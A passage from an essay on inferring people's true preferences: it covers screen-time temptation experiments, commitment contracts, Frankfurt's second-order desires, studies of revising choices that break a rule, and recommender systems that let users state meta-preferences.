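dollars an hour. Habit increases the effect in the long run. According to their estimates, one extra minute of use a day, if kept up, eventually leads to another 0.49 minutes through habit. Those lead to another 0.24, and so on. The total effect of temptation is therefore

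$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49}\approx48\ \text{minutes a day}$$

or 31% of all use. The average hides large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, put the effect below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation and had no other effect. Temptation is stronger than estimated if people still gave in by asking for extra time, and weaker if they sometimes stopped because the limit was a nuisance. The calculation also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. The model predicts that the effect of the limits grows as habits weaken, but the effect shrank slightly. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, so an app that merely offered the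 feature would probably have had less effect. People spent about half of the time that the limits saved on other apps on the same phone. Like the other models of temptation, the calculation treats what people want in advance as their real preference.

The experiment also shows that inferring beliefs from choices can mislead. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they understood that their use was habit-forming. Someone who understands this and acts on it should start cutting down before the bonus begins, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down beforehand by only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. A researcher who saw only their choices would have concluded that they didn't know their use was habit-forming.

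### Commitments made by mistake

People sometimes accept commitments they have no reason to want. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people commitment contracts to go to the gym more often and, separately, contracts to go less often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Someone whose only problem is skipping the gym has no use for a contract to go less, so some people probably took the contract to go more out of confusion or to please the experimenters.

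Allcott and colleagues give several reasons why this is less of a problem for their experiment. Their participants kept limits in place for weeks, whereas the gym contracts were an unfamiliar offer that people accepted or refused once. Participants who set stricter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. On average, participants would give up \$4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which is close to the \$4.62 that temptation cost them over that time, as estimated with the model. I find this fairly convincing for the group as a whole, but about 42% of those asked wouldn't have given up any money, so using a free limit is weak evidence about any one person.

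A commitment can reflect a genuine preference and still hurt the person who makes it. Suppose the smoker prefers abstaining by 1 unit and will feel a pull of 4 units at parties, but expects a pull of only 2. She signs a contract that costs her 3 units whenever she smokes at one:

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| How often she expects to smoke | 73% | 12% |
| Loss she expects per party | 0.73 | 0.48 |
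| How often she smokes | 95% | 50% |
| Actual loss per party | 0.95 | 2.00 |

Signing makes sense given what she expects, and it halves her smoking, but the penalties leave her worse off. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) suggests that real commitment contracts also hurt more people than they help. It also describes workers who met their targets 97% of the time, apparently because the targets were minimums they had set to stop themselves from going home early. The targets therefore don't show how much they ideally wanted to work.

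A commitment could help separate the smoker's goal value from the standing pull when she is at home without cues. Suppose the amount she would pay for a treatment to remove the pull implies that she expects the pull to be 0.5. If she is right, her goal value is −1.5 and, with $m=1$, the distortion in her survey answers is −0.7. If the pull is actually 1, twice what she expects, her goal value is −2 and the distortion is −0.2.

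The researcher now needs to know how well the smoker foresees the pull, and can estimate this by comparing her predictions with her behavior. In the screen-time experiment, people with neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted. Allcott and colleagues infer that participants underestimated temptation by about 25%. If the smoker underestimates the pull by the same proportion, it is about 0.67 and her goal value is about −1.67.

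### Desires about desires

The smoker may also have a view about the urge itself. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He described an unwilling addict, who wants not to act on his desire for the drug, and a willing addict, who is glad to have that desire. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three might take the drug equally often.

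Frankfurt cares most about which desire the person wants to act on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to understand what patients go through, without wanting to give in to it. The idea also applies outside addiction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her desire to go to work is strong enough that she goes every day, but she doesn't endorse it and would rather be a painter.

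In the 1970s, Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen developed related ideas in decision theory and economics. Jeffrey allowed people to have preferences about what they prefer. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. This isn't a contradiction, because the first preference is between actions and the second is between kinds of people to be.

Sen proposed ranking whole preference rankings. Suppose the smoker currently ranks smoking with friends first, smoking alone second and abstaining third. She would most like to have a ranking that puts abstaining first, but she would also prefer one with smoking with friends first, abstaining second and smoking alone last to her current one. A helper who knew this could start with the cigarettes she smokes alone. Her answer to a survey question about whether she wants to quit would not reveal this intermediate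 preference.

### Revising choices that break a rule

Experiments can test whether people treat a choice as a mistake once they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 participants, mostly students, six standard rules for choosing between gambles. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants could either have each rule applied to their choices or choose for themselves, and they accepted the rules about 85% of the time. To check that participants weren't agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, which participants accepted about 10% of the time.

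The participants then chose between gambles for real money. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could change the rule, the choices, both or neither. The table also includes an online version with 500 people and a single rule, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you should still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble.

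| Rule that the choices broke | Changed their choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of those rules, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results suggest that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The online results don't support that conclusion, because people who had accepted a deliberately bad rule were just as likely to change their choices to fit it. Some of them may not have understood the rule, or may have gone along with whatever was on the screen.

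Later studies also make the laboratory result look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the rules. They found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: the one about A, B and C, and one saying that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. They suggest that people may not notice when they have broken the more complicated rules.

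Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the original study's design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the original's bad rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They let people revise all their choices, whether or not these broke a rule. They also picked gambles that might give someone a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the first gamble has slightly better overall odds, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second. Of the violations they could classify clearly, nearly 70% were intentional, meaning the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it.

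A researcher could use the same procedure with a rule that the smoker sets for herself, such as not smoking on weekdays. If the researcher points out that she smoked on Monday, she might call the cigarette a mistake, drop the rule or do neither. But the studies of gambles suggest that her answer could depend on how the researcher presents the conflict. She may answer differently if the researcher reminds her not only of the cigarettes that broke the rule but also of the evenings when she kept to it and wished she hadn't.

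### Building meta-preferences into algorithms

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that any preferences can fit any behavior, proposed inferring a person's goals from their *partial preferences*. These are the small judgments people make when they imagine two situations and one seems better. Researchers might find them by asking short hypothetical questions, or eventually by studying the brain. Each partial preference gets a weight, which the person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) can change. A procedure then combines everything into one reward function.

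Suppose the smoker's partial preferences give a cigarette 2 units for pleasure, 1 for sharing something with her friends and −2.5 for her health. The total is +0.5, which favors smoking. She also thinks the pleasure of smoking shouldn't count for so much. If we halve the weight on pleasure, the total is −0.5. If we reduce it by only a fifth, the total is +0.1 and still favors smoking. Her meta-preference shows which way to move the weight but not how far. Armstrong accepts that some of these choices are arbitrary and aims for a good enough result without claiming it is the only correct one.

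Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin (2022) argue that recommender systems need to account for meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. A recommender can make its predictions more accurate by making people more predictable, so it may change their preferences while learning them. Forbidding all such changes would be too strict, because people sometimes want their preferences to change. Someone who asks for an introduction to jazz may hope to acquire a taste for it. To distinguish this from manipulation, the designer has to know which changes the person wants.

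Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behavior that says little about them. Watching a video to the end doesn't show whether you are glad to be someone who watches such videos. Several recent systems therefore let people say what they want to see. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type requests, such as asking for respectful posts from people who disagree with them. The system scores item $i$ for user $u$ with request $r$ as

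$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\text{usual score}(u,i)+w\,v(u,i,r)$$

where $v$ is a prediction of how well the item fits the request. A language model produces the judgments behind $v$ in advance, and a smaller model learns to imitate them, so the feed can respond immediately.

The weight $w$ determines how much the request counts relative to past behavior. Suppose an angry post has a usual score of 0.9 and scores 0.1 for fitting the request, while a thoughtful post has a usual score of 0.5 and scores 0.9 for fit. The thoughtful post ranks higher only if $w$ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues say that platforms usually set such weights through experiments on their users, though a platform could let people choose $w$. If the company picks the weight that produces the most engagement, it will count people's requests only as much as doing so raises engagement.

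In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, the system gave people a greater sense of control and more satisfaction with their recommendations, without reducing engagement. The result is encouraging, but the study was very small, and film fans choosing what to watch probably face less temptation than people scrolling through a feed. A written request also isn't always a second-order desire. For example, one of the test requests was for films with a green ogre, which is an ordinary wish about what to watch.

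### Whether endorsement should have the last word

A second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than a first-order one. The smoker wants not to want cigarettes, but she might also wish she cared less about what people think of smokers. A researcher who always defers to the next level up may never reach a final answer. Frankfurt replied that the series can end when a person decisively identifies with one of the desires. This is psychologically plausible, because few people have opinions four levels up. But the researcher still has to infer from what the smoker says and does whether she has really made up her mind.

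The desires a person endorses can also be the wrong ones to act on. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and blames himself for being too weak to do it. A system that always acted on the desires Huck endorses would help him overcome his sympathy and turn Jim in.

People may also endorse a goal because it is comfortable to believe they have it. A smoker who has said for twenty years that she wants to quit, but has never tried, may mostly like thinking of herself as someone who is about to. But inaction is weak evidence of insincerity. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, more than half of the participants said they used their phones too much, although only 5% of the people surveyed at the start already used an app to limit their use. When the researchers gave people a tool and helped them set it up,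 most used it. Offering the smoker free and convenient help would be a fairer test of whether she means what she says.

Endorsement is hardest to use as evidence when the system has shaped what people endorse. Kanwal and Tran note that recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. If the platform then asks whether the listener is happy with the feed, the listener will probably say yes, but someone the feed had drawn into a conspiracy theory would probably say yes too. Kanwal and Tran therefore don't treat endorsement as sufficient, and also want changes in preferences to be well informed and protected from manipulation.

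A designer could ask people in advance which changes they would welcome, and count a change as an improvement only if they endorse it both before and after. This would rule out the conspiracy theory for most people and allow the introduction to jazz. But it would rule out some of the best changes too. In one version of Brown's example, the lawyer doesn't realize that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. If someone had asked her the week before, she wouldn't have endorsed the change.
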